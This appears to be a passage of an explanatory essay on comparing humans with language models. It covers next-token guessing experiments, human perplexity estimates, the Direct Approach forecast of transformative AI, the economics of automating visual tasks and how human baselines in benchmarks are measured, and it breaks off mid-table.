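Betting doesn't work well on a large scale. Ren and colleagues tried it online, and most people gave up because they had to set odds on 27 symbols every time. Setting odds on 50,000 tokens would be unworkable.

Modern models predict tokens, so comparing them with these results requires converting bits per character to bits per token. The table assumes an average of 4.5 characters per token, as in the web text used for the later experiments.

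| Estimate | Bits per character | Bits per token | Perplexity per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon, lower limit | 0.6 | 2.7 | 6.5 |
| Ren and colleagues, best sessions | 1.22 | 5.5 | 45 |
| Cover and King, best of 12 subjects | 1.29 | 5.8 | 56 |
| Shannon, upper limit | 1.3 | 5.9 | 58 |
| Ren and colleagues, all sessions | 1.41 | 6.3 | 81 |
| Cover and King, weakest of 12 subjects | 1.90 | 8.6 | 375 |

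Small differences per character become large differences in perplexity, so using 1.41 instead of 1.22 nearly doubles it. The conversion probably also overstates how well people predict, because their texts had no capitals or punctuation, which a model predicting ordinary tokens has to get right.

By 2019 a neural model had reached 1.08 bits per character on Wikipedia text reduced to the same 27 symbols. Ren and colleagues take this as a hint that people may not be able to beat machines at predicting the next character. But they note that the model could use several hundred characters of context, while their own estimates used at most 70.

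### Guessing the next token

*Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction* (Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, 2022) compared people and models on the same text and in the same units. The text came from OpenWebText, a public collection of web pages. The participants were staff and advisers of Redwood Research, the AI safety laboratory where most of the work took place, and members of a Facebook group called Bountied Rationality.

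In the first test, 60 people worked through random passages for $30 an hour. At each point they typed the single token they thought most likely to come next, saw the right answer and moved on. The website didn't let players enter line breaks and some other invisible tokens, so the researchers left out the 6.3% of questions that were impossible to answer correctly.

The players made 18,530 guesses and got 29% right. GPT-3, OpenAI's largest model of 2020, got 56% right on the same data. GPT-Neo-125M, a freely available model with less than a thousandth as many parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), did better than every player. Practice didn't seem to help much. Seven players made more than 500 guesses each, which took around five hours, and scored between 26% and 32%.

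The models might have seen the passages during training. Shlegeris and colleagues tested whether this affected the scores of GPT-Neo and the larger GPT-J, using text from the Pile, the collection used to train both. The smallest model got 48.1% right on passages from its training data and 48.3% on passages its developers had held back, and the larger models showed equally small differences. Memorisation therefore can't explain much of the gap between these models and people, but the test did not cover GPT-3.

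Tokenisation, the way software cuts text into tokens, is a more serious problem. A player who correctly expects a long or unusual word still has to know which fragment of it counts as the next token, and none of the players had studied this closely. When the researchers kept only the tokens that were whole words, 62% of the total, the gap between people and models became much smaller. They couldn't tell how much of the change came from removing confusing fragments, because the filter also removed many rare names, which models know better than people do. The difference between 29% and 56% therefore partly reflects how familiar people and models were with tokens.

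Other researchers avoided most of this problem by using words. Shlegeris and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Goldstein and others in which 50 people predicted the transcript of a podcast. Their pooled answers were right 28% of the time, against 36% for GPT-2. Pooling usually improves guesses, so a typical individual would presumably have done worse. A single podcast isn't representative of written English, but the study is useful because it found the same ordering with different people and different text. In a 1997 study, eight people filled in missing words and got 26% right, even though they could also read what came after the gap.

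Beating people who have practiced for five hours may also not be enough to call a machine superhuman. People call a Go program superhuman when it beats players who have trained for years and whom competition has selected from a large population. Nobody has trained like that for next-token prediction. Shlegeris and colleagues think that some people could beat the smaller models with enough practice, but that even the best would very probably lose to substantially larger ones. The flat scores of the seven most persistent players support this view, although five hours is very little practice.

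### Estimating human perplexity from pairs

Developers train language models to minimise log loss rather than to maximise top-1 accuracy, so Shlegeris and colleagues also estimated human log loss. In this second test, 54 people read up to 120 tokens from the start of a web page and then saw two candidates for the next token. One was the real next token and the other came from GPT-2 small (117 million parameters). Players estimated the probability that the first candidate was the real one. Nineteen people completed a set of 40 questions and eleven completed a set of 80, which gave 1,640 comparisons.

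A comparison between two tokens seems a long way from a probability over 50,000, but some algebra connects them. Write h(x) for the probability that a person gives to token x, and y for the real next token. The player's answer gives the ratio r(x, y) = h(x)/h(y). Since all the probabilities add up to 1, dividing each of them by h(y) and adding up gives 1/h(y), and therefore:

h(y) = 1 / Σ r(x, y), where the sum runs over every token x

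Suppose a language has three tokens, and the person thinks the two wrong ones are 0.6 and 0.4 times as likely as the right one. The ratios, including 1 for the right token, add up to 2, so the person gives the right token a probability of 0.5.

With a real vocabulary, the researchers would have to ask about 50,000 such questions for each position in the text. But most tokens are so unlikely that they add almost nothing to the sum, so the researchers used importance sampling, which means drawing likely items more often and correcting for it afterwards. They drew the alternative tokens from GPT-2 small, which produces token x with probability g(x), and divided each ratio r(x, y) by g(x). On average this gives Σ g(x) × r(x, y)/g(x), where g(x) cancels to leave the sum they wanted. They can then estimate that sum from a handful of draws instead of asking about every token.

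Such an estimate can still vary wildly from one set of draws to another. To steady it, the researchers multiplied each term by g(y), the model's own probability for the real token:

g(y)/h(y) ≈ average of [g(y)/g(x)] × r(x, y)

If the person assigns every token the same probability as GPT-2 does, each term equals 1. The logarithm of the average is the number of bits by which the person's loss on that token exceeds GPT-2's. Averaging this excess over many positions and adding GPT-2's known loss gives the human loss. The method has to combine answers from different players, so it assumes that everyone has the same probabilities for a given passage, which can't be quite true.

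### Why the reward had to be weighted

Players who know that one candidate came from a language model can also use their beliefs about the model when they answer. Suppose a player thinks that token A has a 30% chance of coming next and token B a 10% chance, and believes that GPT-2 would produce them with the same probabilities. The chance that A is real and B is generated (0.3 × 0.1) then equals the chance that B is real and A is generated (0.1 × 0.3), so the player's best answer is a 50% chance that A is real. The researchers want the answer to be 75%, because the player considers A three times as likely as B. Anyone who thought GPT-2 imitated web text perfectly would always answer 50% and reveal nothing about which token they thought more likely to come next.

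Shlegeris and colleagues solved this by changing the payoff. If A is the real token, the player scores g(A) × log p, where p is the probability the player gave to A. If B is real, the player scores g(B) × log(1 − p). In the example, the two cases now carry weights of 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.3 and 0.1 × 0.3 × 0.1, a ratio of three to one, so the best answer is 75%. In general, the expected score is g(A) × g(B) × [h(A) log p + h(B) log(1 − p)]. The model's probabilities only scale the expected score, so the best answer is always h(A)/(h(A) + h(B)).

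That holds for a player who understands the scoring and plays to maximise the expected score. The website told people to play as though the wrong token had been picked at random from all the others. Some players still found the scoring system confusing.

### How far to trust the estimate

People did worse than GPT-2 small, and Shlegeris and colleagues describe the gap as much larger than half a bit. The errors in this estimate don't all bias it in the same direction.

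The sampling makes people look better than they are. A few rare draws add very large terms to the average, and a small sample usually misses them, so the estimated loss is too low. The researchers tested the method on models whose real loss they knew. With about 40 draws per passage, the estimate was up to 0.5 bits too low for a tiny model that differed greatly from GPT-2 small. They had only about ten draws per passage for the human players, so the error there may be larger, and correcting it would put people even further behind.

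Poor calibration works in the opposite direction, by raising a player's measured loss. Suppose GPT-2 small gives the real token a probability of 0.2 and the alternative 0.4. A player who agrees that the alternative is twice as likely contributes a term of 1, which means no extra loss. A player who is 99% sure of the alternative contributes 49.5, and if every draw for that passage went the same way, the extra loss would be 5.6 bits. Both players prefer the same wrong token and differ only in confidence. Shlegeris and colleagues accept that human perplexity is probably high partly because people are bad at stating probabilities, and not only because they are bad at predicting text.

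The answer scale may have added to this. Players could choose only 1%, 99% or a multiple of 10% in between, so nobody could express odds of a thousand to one. The researchers rounded the models' answers to the same 11 steps, and then to fewer. Coarser rounding made the models' perplexity much worse but hardly changed the human figure, which suggests that people's finer distinctions contained little information.

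Tokenisation matters less in this test because the player sees both candidates. The conclusion was the same when the researchers kept only whole words, and when they repeatedly left out a random half of the players. But the sample included only 120 positions in the text, and log loss varies a lot between tokens.

The first test needs no stated probabilities, so poor calibration can't explain why people did worse on it. The second shows people the tokens, which removes much of the difficulty of guessing where a token ends. Together they make it likely that people are worse predictors than models of this kind, but neither supports an exact figure for human perplexity. Peer review prompted the extra analysis of tokenisation and rounding. Afterwards, one of the researchers called the original results slightly overstated but remained confident that people predict much worse than even the smallest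 models in practical use for generating text.

### Where the figure of 12 came from

A different, widely circulated estimate comes from a 2020 talk by the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, who put human perplexity at 12 and GPT-3's at 20.5, which would make people much better predictors. A contributor to an online discussion, *Where is human level on text prediction*, traced the human figure to a different dataset from GPT-3's. Shlegeris and colleagues think this mismatch matters little because GPT-2 gets similar scores on both datasets. They object instead to how the human figure was produced.

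Shen, Oualil and colleagues (2017) derived the 12 in *Estimation of gap between current language models and human performance* from people's ratings of sentences, not from their word predictions. People rated sentences from 0 ("clearly inhuman") to 3 ("clearly human"), and the researchers divided the number of 3s by the number of 0s. They fitted a cubic curve relating this ratio to perplexity for several language models, then extended it to the ratio for human sentences. Their best model was a small network far below human quality, so they had to extend the curve well past the last data point, where a cubic can be far off even if it fits the few available points closely.

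Shannon's figures allow a rough check of the claim. A perplexity of 12 is about 3.6 bits per word. Shannon gives the average English word as 4.5 letters, or 5.5 characters with the space, so the claim implies about 0.65 bits per character. This is less than half of what Ren and colleagues measured across all their sessions and close to Shannon's lower limit for an ideal predictor. People would have to be almost perfect at predicting newspaper text for the claim to be right.

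OpenAI has published another low figure, a human perplexity of about 1 to 2 on a test called LAMBADA, where GPT-3 scored 3. It gave no source, and Shlegeris and colleagues suspect the figure was an educated guess. The test covers only single words that can be guessed from the wider passage, so even a correct figure would be weak evidence of how well people predict ordinary text.

### When people's answers are the standard

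Psychologists use a different method, the cloze task, in which many people complete the same unfinished sentence. A word's cloze probability is the share of people who give that word. The group's answers in effect form a probability distribution over words, which no individual could write down.

*Learning to vary* (2025), which trains language models to reproduce the spread of people's answers, gives an example in which a group of people continued "There are now rumblings that". In the 35 answers it prints, "are" appears six times, "can" appears four times, and eleven words appear only once. If the text had continued with "the", which two people gave, the group's loss would have been about 4.1 bits. If it had continued with a company's name, the loss would have been infinite, because nobody gave one. Oh and Linzen (2025) estimate in *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman*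 that reliably distinguishing the probabilities of two unlikely words would take many millions of participants. Cloze data are therefore good for common completions but can't supply a human log loss for ordinary text, because unlikely words account for much of the total.

Human guesses can still show how closely models agree with people. Jacobs and Grobol (2026), in *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction*, compared the Pythia family of models with at least 100 human answers to each of 3,085 sentence openings. The largest model they tested, with 2.8 billion parameters, matched people best, and its probabilities correlated with people's at 0.49. But where three-quarters of people gave the same word, the model gave that word a probability of only about 25%. Jacobs and McCarthy (2020), in *The human unlikeness of neural language models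 in next-word prediction*, found the same shortfall in three earlier models, especially for content words such as nouns and verbs.

In a cloze task, the right answer is whatever people say, so no model can beat them. The sentence openings have no real next word to predict. An author may well avoid the completion that three-quarters of readers expect, and a model trained on what authors wrote should then spread its probability more widely than readers do. A model that agrees poorly with cloze answers may therefore still predict real text better than people do.

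Reading times support the same conclusion. People read predictable words faster, so a model whose predictions resemble theirs should be good at predicting where they slow down. Oh and Linzen report that in earlier studies, models that predicted text better also matched reading times better. From about 2022, the models that predicted text best matched reading times less well, because words were more predictable to them than to readers. This evidence is indirect, but it doesn't require readers to know about tokens or state probabilities.

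The three papers from 2025 and 2026 compare models' expectations with people's, but none tests people against a current model on ordinary text. Jacobs and Grobol's largest model is also tiny by 2026 standards. GPT-3 was already so far ahead of people in Shlegeris and colleagues' test that a newer model would be unlikely to reverse the result. We would learn more about people's ability from a new test in which the players had months of practice and guessed whole words.

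### Predicting is not writing

GPT-2 wrote worse than most people, but it seems to have predicted the next word better. Shlegeris and colleagues attribute this to a difference between the tasks. Someone writing a hotel review can choose to mention the breakfast, the staff or the street noise next. A predictor has to estimate how often reviewers choose each topic and how they word it, including spelling and punctuation habits that don't affect whether the review makes sense.

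Memory gives models a further advantage. Oh and Linzen give the example of a sentence about where Elvis Presley was born. A reader who has forgotten the town can't predict "Tupelo", but the fact probably appears many times in a model's training data. An English-speaking child has heard or read at most about 100 million words by the age of 12, while Meta trained Llama 3 on as many as 15 trillion, or 150,000 times as many. Models can also use the exact wording of all the earlier text, so when a passage repeats earlier sentences, they give the repeated words probabilities close to 1. People predict the repeated words much less accurately.

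When the results of the guessing games first appeared online, a critic objected that the comparison was misleading because developers build language models to compete with people at writing. We would say a robot plays tennis as well as a person if it wins as many matches, regardless of how well it predicts an opponent's next muscle movement. The critic proposed a different standard, the perplexity at which judges can no longer tell a model's long passages from human ones.

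The researchers replied that they had set out to compare people and models on the task models are trained to do, not on the quality of their writing. They also pointed out that the proposed standard resembles the method behind the figure of 12. Their results give another reason to doubt that method. GPT-2 predicted better than people but wrote clearly worse text, so the perplexity at which a model writes as well as people do wouldn't be the perplexity of a human predictor.

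The critic also argued that people beat models at writing whole passages, because whatever a person writes is by definition something people write, while a model soon produces text that no person would write. A defender of the experiment replied that if the target is whatever people write, no machine can ever do better than people.

I think the researchers are right about what they measured, but I agree with the critic about what matters for automation, since clients pay for a translation or a report, not for probabilities. GPT-2 was probably better than people at predicting web text by 2019, when its writing was still plainly worse than theirs. Forecasters therefore can't use the point at which a model's loss matches a person's to predict when the model will be able to do that person's work, though the trend in loss might still help them in other ways.

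## Can prediction loss forecast automation?

One critic of the guessing games proposed calling a model human-level when judges can no longer tell its long passages from human ones. *Scaling transformative autoregressive models* (Barnett and Besiroglu, 2023) turns a similar standard into a calculation. Its method, known as the Direct Approach, uses a model's loss to estimate how much text a judge would have to read to tell that the model wrote it. The method then estimates the computing power needed to train a model that could pass for human over the length of a given task. Researchers at MIT have used loss more narrowly, to work out whether accurate enough software would cost less than the workers who do a task now.

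### The part of the loss that training can remove

The Direct Approach compares a model with human text itself, not with a human predictor. If p stands for the true probabilities of what people write next and q for the model's probabilities, the model's expected loss has two parts:

H(p, q) = H(p) + D(p‖q), where D(p‖q) = Σ p(x) ln [p(x)/q(x)]

H(p) is the entropy of the text, the loss of an ideal predictor. D is the divergence, the extra loss from using the wrong probabilities. These formulas use natural logarithms, so the unit is the nat, which equals about 1.44 bits.

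Suppose people are equally likely to write "tea" or "coffee" after some phrase, and a model assigns "tea" a probability of 80% and "coffee" 20%. The entropy of people's choices is 0.693 nats and the model's average loss is 0.916, so the divergence is the remaining 0.223. Better training can reduce only the divergence. If it reached zero, the model would write exactly as people do, and no judge could tell its writing from theirs.

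To estimate the divergence, Barnett and Besiroglu used a scaling law, an equation that predicts a model's loss from its size and the amount of training data. Hoffmann and colleagues had fitted this one to earlier training runs in 2022:

loss = E + A/N^α + B/T^β

N is the number of parameters and T is the number of training tokens. As both grow, the last two terms shrink towards zero but E stays the same. Barnett and Besiroglu treat E as the entropy of text and the other two terms as the divergence.

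Epoch AI, the research organisation where both of them worked, later used the method to build a forecast, with A = 306, B = 411, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. With those values, a model the size of DeepMind's Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, has a divergence of about 0.23 nats per token, almost the same as in the tea and coffee example.

### How long a judge needs

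A hypothetical judge knows both sets of probabilities exactly and reads a text one token at a time, starting from even odds on whether a person or the model wrote it. Each token shifts the log odds by the logarithm of the ratio between its two probabilities. A single token can shift them towards the wrong answer, but the average shift is D nats towards the right one. The judge stops on reaching a chosen confidence c in either answer, when the log odds in favour of that answer are ln(c/(1−c)).

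A judge who stops at 90% confidence should be right 90% of the time and wrong 10% of the time. The log odds in favour of the truth at the stopping point therefore average:

c × ln(c/(1−c)) − (1−c) × ln(c/(1−c)) = (2c − 1) ln(c/(1−c))

The log odds rise by D per token on average, so dividing this total by D gives the expected number of tokens. (A result by the statistician Abraham Wald justifies the division even though the stopping point depends on the text.) Real judges are slower than an ideal one, so Barnett and Besiroglu multiply by a slowdown factor S:

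expected tokens = S × (2c − 1) ln(c/(1−c)) / D

For 90% confidence, multiplying ln 9 (about 2.20) by 0.8 gives 1.76. Dividing that by a divergence of 0.1 nats shows that the ideal judge needs about 18 tokens. A human judge with a slowdown of 50 needs about 880 tokens, or some 650 English words.

Barnett and Besiroglu call this number the model's k-performance and illustrate it with chess. If a grandmaster needs 250 moves on average to tell a program from another grandmaster, and hardly any game lasts that long, the program probably plays about as well as a grandmaster. Epoch applied the same reasoning to science, starting from a typical paper of about 5,600 tokens.

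Passing for human over a longer text takes far more computing power. If developers split their computing power optimally between parameters and data, the divergence falls only as the 0.154th power of the computing power. To make the judge need 8,800 tokens instead of 880, they would have to cut the divergence to a tenth, which takes about three million times as much computing power.

### Why the result is an upper bound

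The method assumes that a model can program if an expert can't tell its software projects from a good programmer's, even by checking whether the code runs. A model can also be competent without imitating people, as when a Go program plays superbly in a style that no person would use. Because other ways of acquiring an ability may take less computing power than perfect imitation, the computing power needed for imitation is an upper bound on the computing power needed for the ability.

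Barnett describes the method this way in *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, but says he isn't predicting that developers will train models to copy people exactly. He also thought the most likely outcome was that the framework would be useless for forecasting.

Sempere (2023), in *Review of Epoch's Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, calls the approach elegant but says its conditions deserve more emphasis. The bound holds only if the scaling law continues to hold far beyond the data used to fit it, and if language roughly satisfies the mathematical assumptions of the derivation. One assumption is that the statistics of language stay the same over time, and Sempere wonders whether this is true of texts that contain new scientific discoveries.

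The text also has to contain the work itself. A software repository more or less does, but a scientific paper only reports experiments that somebody had to run, so a model could write a convincing paper with invented results. Barnett and Besiroglu allow the judge any tools and unlimited time, so their judge could in principle repeat the experiments, but any estimate of the slowdown factor for such a judge would be pure speculation.

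### From a staff poll to a date

Barnett and Besiroglu proposed an experiment to measure the slowdown. Volunteers would reveal a text one word at a time and stop when they were 90% sure whether a person had written it. The researchers would then compare the volunteers' speed with the ideal judge's. Epoch had no reliable data on the slowdown when it made its forecast, so it polled its own staff. The poll gave a median of 53.1, a 15th percentile of 9.84 and an 85th percentile of 290. A second poll gave an 80% range of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens for the length of text that matters.

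The result depends mostly on these guesses, because each tenfold gain in length requires so much computing power. Moving the slowdown from its 15th to its 85th percentile changes the required computing power by a factor of more than a billion. If the two guesses are independent, their combined 80% range covers about 18 orders of magnitude. Barnett and Besiroglu had criticised an earlier forecast, which compared AI training with biological processes, for spanning more than 20. They argue that experiments could narrow their own range, which is an advantage if someone runs those experiments.

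The middle values of Epoch's two ranges imply a divergence of about 0.004 nats. Under the scaling law, reaching that divergence would take roughly 5 × 10³⁴ arithmetic operations of training, billions of times more than the largest training run in 2023. Epoch then lowered its estimates because they were upper bounds. It multiplied the number of orders of magnitude between each estimate and 10²⁵ operations, the size of that largest run, by 5/7. This step alone reduces 5 × 10³⁴ to about 10³². Epoch based the fraction on its opinion that the bound is probably no more than a few orders of magnitude too high.

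Epoch combined these requirements with projections of spending, hardware and algorithms to forecast "transformative" AI, meaning AI that could change the world as much as the industrial revolution did. The model put the chance of such AI at 10% by 2025, 50% by 2029 and 90% by 2084. Epoch warned that these probabilities were not its authors' overall views.

*XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* replaced Epoch's figures for spending and algorithms with those of participants in the forecasting tournament mentioned earlier. The model still implied transformative AI by 2070, although the participants gave that less than a 20% chance. They must therefore have disagreed with the model's assumptions as well as some of its inputs.

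Epoch revised the forecast several times in 2023. It added the correction for the upper bound in July, fixed a bug in August that had made some requirements far too low, and raised its estimates of investment growth and algorithmic progress in October. According to the last entry in its log, from March 2024, Epoch disabled the interactive version to suit a new website. The log has no entry withdrawing the method.

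### Where the bound can fail

Whatever its size, the slowdown factor may not describe people well. Sempere points out that judges could notice how slowly they were updating and correct for it. If judges with a slowdown of 50 wait until they feel 90% sure, they have collected fifty times the evidence that 90% confidence requires, so they will almost never be wrong. With practice, they should learn to stop much sooner.

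Barnett and Besiroglu also describe judges who notice only one token in fifty but interpret it correctly. These judges would be right 90% of the time, so the objection doesn't apply to them. Sempere suspects that people also sometimes read evidence as pointing the wrong way.

He also worries about models whose output is nearly perfect but occasionally has errors that show a machine made it, as image generators' output did with malformed hands. This is a more serious problem, because training loss measures how well a model predicts human-written text, while a judge reads text the model wrote.

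Suppose a model matches human probabilities exactly, except that one token in a hundred is nonsense that no person would write. Its divergence on human text is −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats. With a slowdown of 50, a judge needs about 8,800 tokens to detect the model, according to the formula. But anyone reading the model's own writing will meet the first nonsense after about 100 tokens on average, and will recognise it at once. The loss can therefore make a model look much harder to detect than it is, and the method's upper bound on the computing power needed may be too low.

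The entropy term, E, causes a similar problem because nobody can observe the entropy of human text directly. Researchers estimate E by fitting it together with the other four numbers in the scaling law, and Sempere compares it to a "dangling parameter". Suppose that 0.01 nats of the fitted E is actually divergence that this kind of model can never remove. With a slowdown of 50, judges would then identify the model after about 8,800 tokens on average, however much computing power its developers used. For longer tasks, the method would provide no upper bound. An error of 0.01 nats is small compared with the total loss, but it is more than twice the divergence that Epoch's median inputs require.

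The scaling law also describes loss on the internet data used to fit it. A model can reduce its average loss by predicting advertisements and forum posts better, without improving at science. Barnett and Besiroglu acknowledge that the law applies only to the models and data it was fitted to, and that nobody had yet tested their method empirically.

Companies now train language models further with reinforcement learning, which can reward a correct answer whether or not it resembles human writing. A model trained this way to solve mathematics problems may write in a style that any judge would recognise as a machine's within a few lines. Its k-performance would then be very low, even though its answers could be better than a mathematician's. The upper-bound argument still holds, since perfect imitation would be enough to acquire the ability. But the bound may now be much further above the computing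 power that companies need, and loss on human text can fail to reflect much of what the extra training adds.

### Pricing a visual task

The MIT researchers avoid several of these difficulties by studying tasks in which someone looks at something and assigns it to a category. Such tasks have a limited set of answers, and a model can match people's accuracy on them without imitating anyone.

Svanberg, Li and colleagues (2024) wrote *Beyond AI Exposure* to estimate how fast automation will spread, which exposure ratings can't predict. Their model estimates how well a system would have to perform a task, what kind of system could do so, and whether it would pay to build one. Fortune (2024) reported their finding that only 23% of the pay workers receive for tasks exposed to computer vision is for tasks that firms could save money by automating, because AI systems have large upfront costs.

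That calculation treated each task as either worth automating or not. Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues (2026), in *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, allow a firm to buy a less accurate system and keep people for the rest of the work. They studied 420 visual tasks from O*NET. In 2023, they had asked 3,778 people familiar with the occupations how often workers make mistakes on these tasks. They set the workers' typical accuracy as the level a machine must reach, and converted it to a loss.

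Li and colleagues trained image-recognition models in 80 settings to find out what accuracy costs, varying the number of categories from 2 to 500, the images per category from 13 to 1,300, and the size of the model. The resulting scaling law shows strongly diminishing returns, so the last few points of accuracy can cost far more than the first. They then added up the costs of engineers, data and computing, and compared the total with the wages a system would save.

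The remaining step is to convert loss into working time. Before anyone looks at an image, the uncertainty about its category is H_task. Workers normally reduce it to H_req, the loss that corresponds to their usual accuracy. If a model has already reduced it to H_AI, people have less left to do, and the share of labour saved is:

(H_task − H_AI) / (H_task − H_req), up to a maximum of 1

A value of 1 means that the model is as accurate as the workers and can replace them in the visual part of the task. Li and colleagues justify the formula with psychological experiments in which the time people take to choose rises linearly with the entropy of the choice.

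### Identifying animals

In O*NET, one task of zoologists and wildlife biologists is to analyse the characteristics of animals to identify and classify them. Li and colleagues' results give this task an average of 260 categories and 7.13% of working time. (Elsewhere they use 500 species as an example.) They don't report the accuracy it requires, so the calculation below assumes that biologists are right 90% of the time and a model 60%. The losses come from the curve Li and colleagues fitted to their experiments.

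| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty before anyone looks, if all categories are equally likely (ln 260) | 5.56 nats |
| Loss of a biologist who is right 90% of the time | 0.52 nats |
| Loss of a model that is right 60% of the time | 1.95 nats |
| Share of labour saved: (5.56 − 1.95) / (5.56 − 0.52) | 72% |

If a task takes 7.13% of the biologist's working time, cutting that time by 72% saves about 5.1% of the week. This matches the 5.13% that Li and colleagues report, all of which comes from partial automation. Their figure may be an average across industries that do and don't adopt a system. If so, the adopters would save more.

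The formula implies that a model that is wrong four times in ten would save 72% of the labour, which is hard to believe. A loss of 1.95 nats corresponds to about seven equally likely species, so the formula treats the model as having narrowed 260 possibilities to seven. But those seven will tend to look alike. A biologist can rule out an elephant instantly and then spend an hour deciding between two species of bat. If biologists spend most of their time on the final choice, the real saving is far below 72%.

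The experiments behind the formula give it only limited support, because many of them timed quick choices between simple options. Li and colleagues also assume that machine work can perfectly replace human work, although they cite a large experiment in which seeing an AI system's predictions did not always make radiologists more accurate.

Cost is the other obstacle. Li and colleagues estimate that the engineering for one system costs about $3.5 million over five years. If a biologist costs an employer $100,000 a year, the system would save $5,130 of that. At the paper's discount rate of 5%, an employer would need about 150 biologists to recover the engineering costs, not counting data and computing, and few organisations employ that many.

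### Who shares the cost

If every firm has to build its own systems, only 10.8% of visual tasks, measured by pay, are worth automating (8.4% partially and 2.4% fully). More than 99.99% of firms would automate nothing, because most firms are small. The share of tasks worth automating rises to 96.7% if all the firms in an industry group share one system for each task, and to 99.6% if the whole economy does. These cases assume the same technology and differ only in how many customers split the fixed costs.

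The 23% figure from 2024 and the 10.8% figure from 2026 come from different models, because Li and colleagues used new experiments and new estimates of costs and task complexity. The fall therefore doesn't mean that automation became less attractive.

Li and colleagues conclude that partial automation is often the best arrangement even in the long run. Their results support this only when few firms share a system. When the whole economy shares one, full automation accounts for 95.8 of the 99.6 percentage points. Whether people keep part of the work therefore depends on whether software companies can sell the same system to many employers. That is easier with a system that reads X-rays than with one that inspects a single factory's unusual product.

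The firm-level figure may also be too low for 2026. The engineering costs come from an IBM project that forecast trends in data over time, not a vision project, and the experiments used models with at most 88 million parameters. A firm that can get accurate enough answers by sending its images to a general-purpose model doesn't need a $3.5 million project. Li and colleagues acknowledge that existing models are good enough for some tasks. But even if shared systems did nearly all the visual work, that work would account for less than 4% of total US pay, because most paid work isn't visual classification.

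Some of the inputs are also doubtful. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, estimated how many decisions and categories each task involves, and five researchers checked its answers. The results list only one category for airport screeners' task of watching for dangerous people whose pictures are posted at checkpoints. A choice with one option involves no uncertainty, so there would be nothing to decide. The results also treat the screeners' task of monitoring passenger flow "to ensure order and efficiency" as fully automatable, although a camera that detects a disorderly queue can't restore order.

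The accuracy required of each system comes from about ten survey answers per task, in which respondents estimated how often workers make mistakes. Nobody tested any workers. If biologists are right 80% of the time instead of 90%, the same model saves 79% of their labour instead of 72%. More importantly, a system would then need only 80% accuracy to take over the identification completely, which could be much cheaper to achieve.

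## How should human performance be measured for comparison?

Researchers who test people directly, instead of using a survey as Li and colleagues did, have to choose who takes part, which items to include, what help to allow and how to score the answers. Each choice can change whether a machine counts as "human-level", so a human score means little unless researchers report how they obtained it.

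### How often researchers test people

Most tests of language models have no human baseline. For *Measuring what Matters* (2025), Bean, Kearns and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 papers that introduced benchmarks, or standard tests, at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. They report that 32.4% of the papers compared the models with a human baseline. Their counts of papers with a baseline (146) and without one (305) add up to 451, six more than the number reviewed, and the 32.4% seems to be based on that total. Dividing by 445 instead gives 32.8%, so the discrepancy hardly matters.

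The reviewers' judgement is a bigger source of doubt, because two reviewers of the same paper agreed only about 80% of the time on whether it had a human baseline. The estimate therefore can't be more precise than "about a third". The review also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without peer review.

Wei, Paskov and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reviewed 115 human baselines and concluded that existing methods are neither rigorous enough nor documented well enough to measure how far people and models differ, even though researchers often call models "super-human". They assessed the baselines with a checklist for designing, carrying out and reporting them. The checklist is based on recommendations from measurement theory and earlier work on AI evaluation.

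*From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (Romero, Martínez-Plumed, Wei and colleagues, 2026) lists some common failings found by reviews of studies that compare people and models: researchers tested few people or whoever was easy to recruit, gave people and models different sets of items, and reported no uncertainty.

Poor documentation can do as much damage as a poor sample. If researchers report only that "humans" scored 72%, readers can't tell whether those humans were three colleagues or 300 strangers, so they can't judge whether a machine's 75% is an achievement.

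### Ordinary adults or experts?

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, proposes comparing AI systems with a sample of ordinary adults on ten mental faculties, including attention, memory and reasoning. The sample would match the demographics of the adult population, except that everyone in it would have at least an upper secondary education, because many real-world situations require knowledge that people learn at school. A system's result on each faculty would be the percentage of the sample it outperforms.

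A sample of the general adult population is a sensible reference for abilities that nearly every adult uses, but a poor one for specialised work. Hardly anyone in it could translate a Japanese contract into Chinese, so a machine that produced a barely usable draft would outperform almost everybody, and a client would still not know whether to hire a translator.

*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measures how well people and AI models choose machine-learning experiments and interpret the results. Its human participants were 24 specialists who had research experience directly related to their tasks and had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, NVIDIA and the University of Oxford. At least two of them attempted each of the eight tasks, and the best attempt at each task was used as the human baseline.

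Forecasts of automation usually need a baseline between the two, drawn from the people employers now pay to do the work. The typical worker's performance matters more than the best worker's, because most clients don't get the best translator. But the quality of professional work varies a great deal, as the ranks of the human reference translations showed, so one worker per task isn't enough.

### Average, best of two or any of ten

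Even for the same group of people, "human level" can mean very different scores. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from a few coloured grids. Its human test-takers averaged 60%, but every task was solved by at least two of them. A machine that scored 80% would be well above human level if that means the average score, but well below it if that means the 100% that the test-takers achieved collectively.

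If each person solves a task with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of n people solves it is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. The table applies this formula to two invented tests on which the average person scores 60%, to show how quickly the human standard rises.

| What counts as the human score | Every task has a 60% success rate | Half the tasks have 90%, half have 30% |
|---|---|---|
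| Average person | 60% | 60% |
| Better of two people on each task | 84% | 75% |
| Any of ten people on each task | 99.99% | 98.6% |

A machine that scores 80% on both tests beats the average person on each, but does not beat the any-of-ten score on either. It scores below the best-of-two score on the first test and above it on the second, even though the average person finds the two tests equally hard.

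The 99% any-of-ten figure describes a team that always knows which of its members has the right answer, and no individual needs to have scored anywhere near that high. It is good evidence that people can solve the tasks, which helps rule out broken or impossible items, but it doesn't measure how well one person does on the test. Machines also benefit from repeated attempts. A machine that solves each task 60% of the time would reach 84% if it made two independent attempts and the researchers counted the better one.

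*AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) gives enough detail to show the effect in real data. It tested whether AI models can build software agents for businesses, such as one that checks suppliers' invoices against contracts. Two people attempted each of the seven tasks, as did an agent running on Anthropic's Opus 4.8.

| Software to build | Weaker person | Stronger person | Average of the two | AI agent |
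|---|---|---|---|---|
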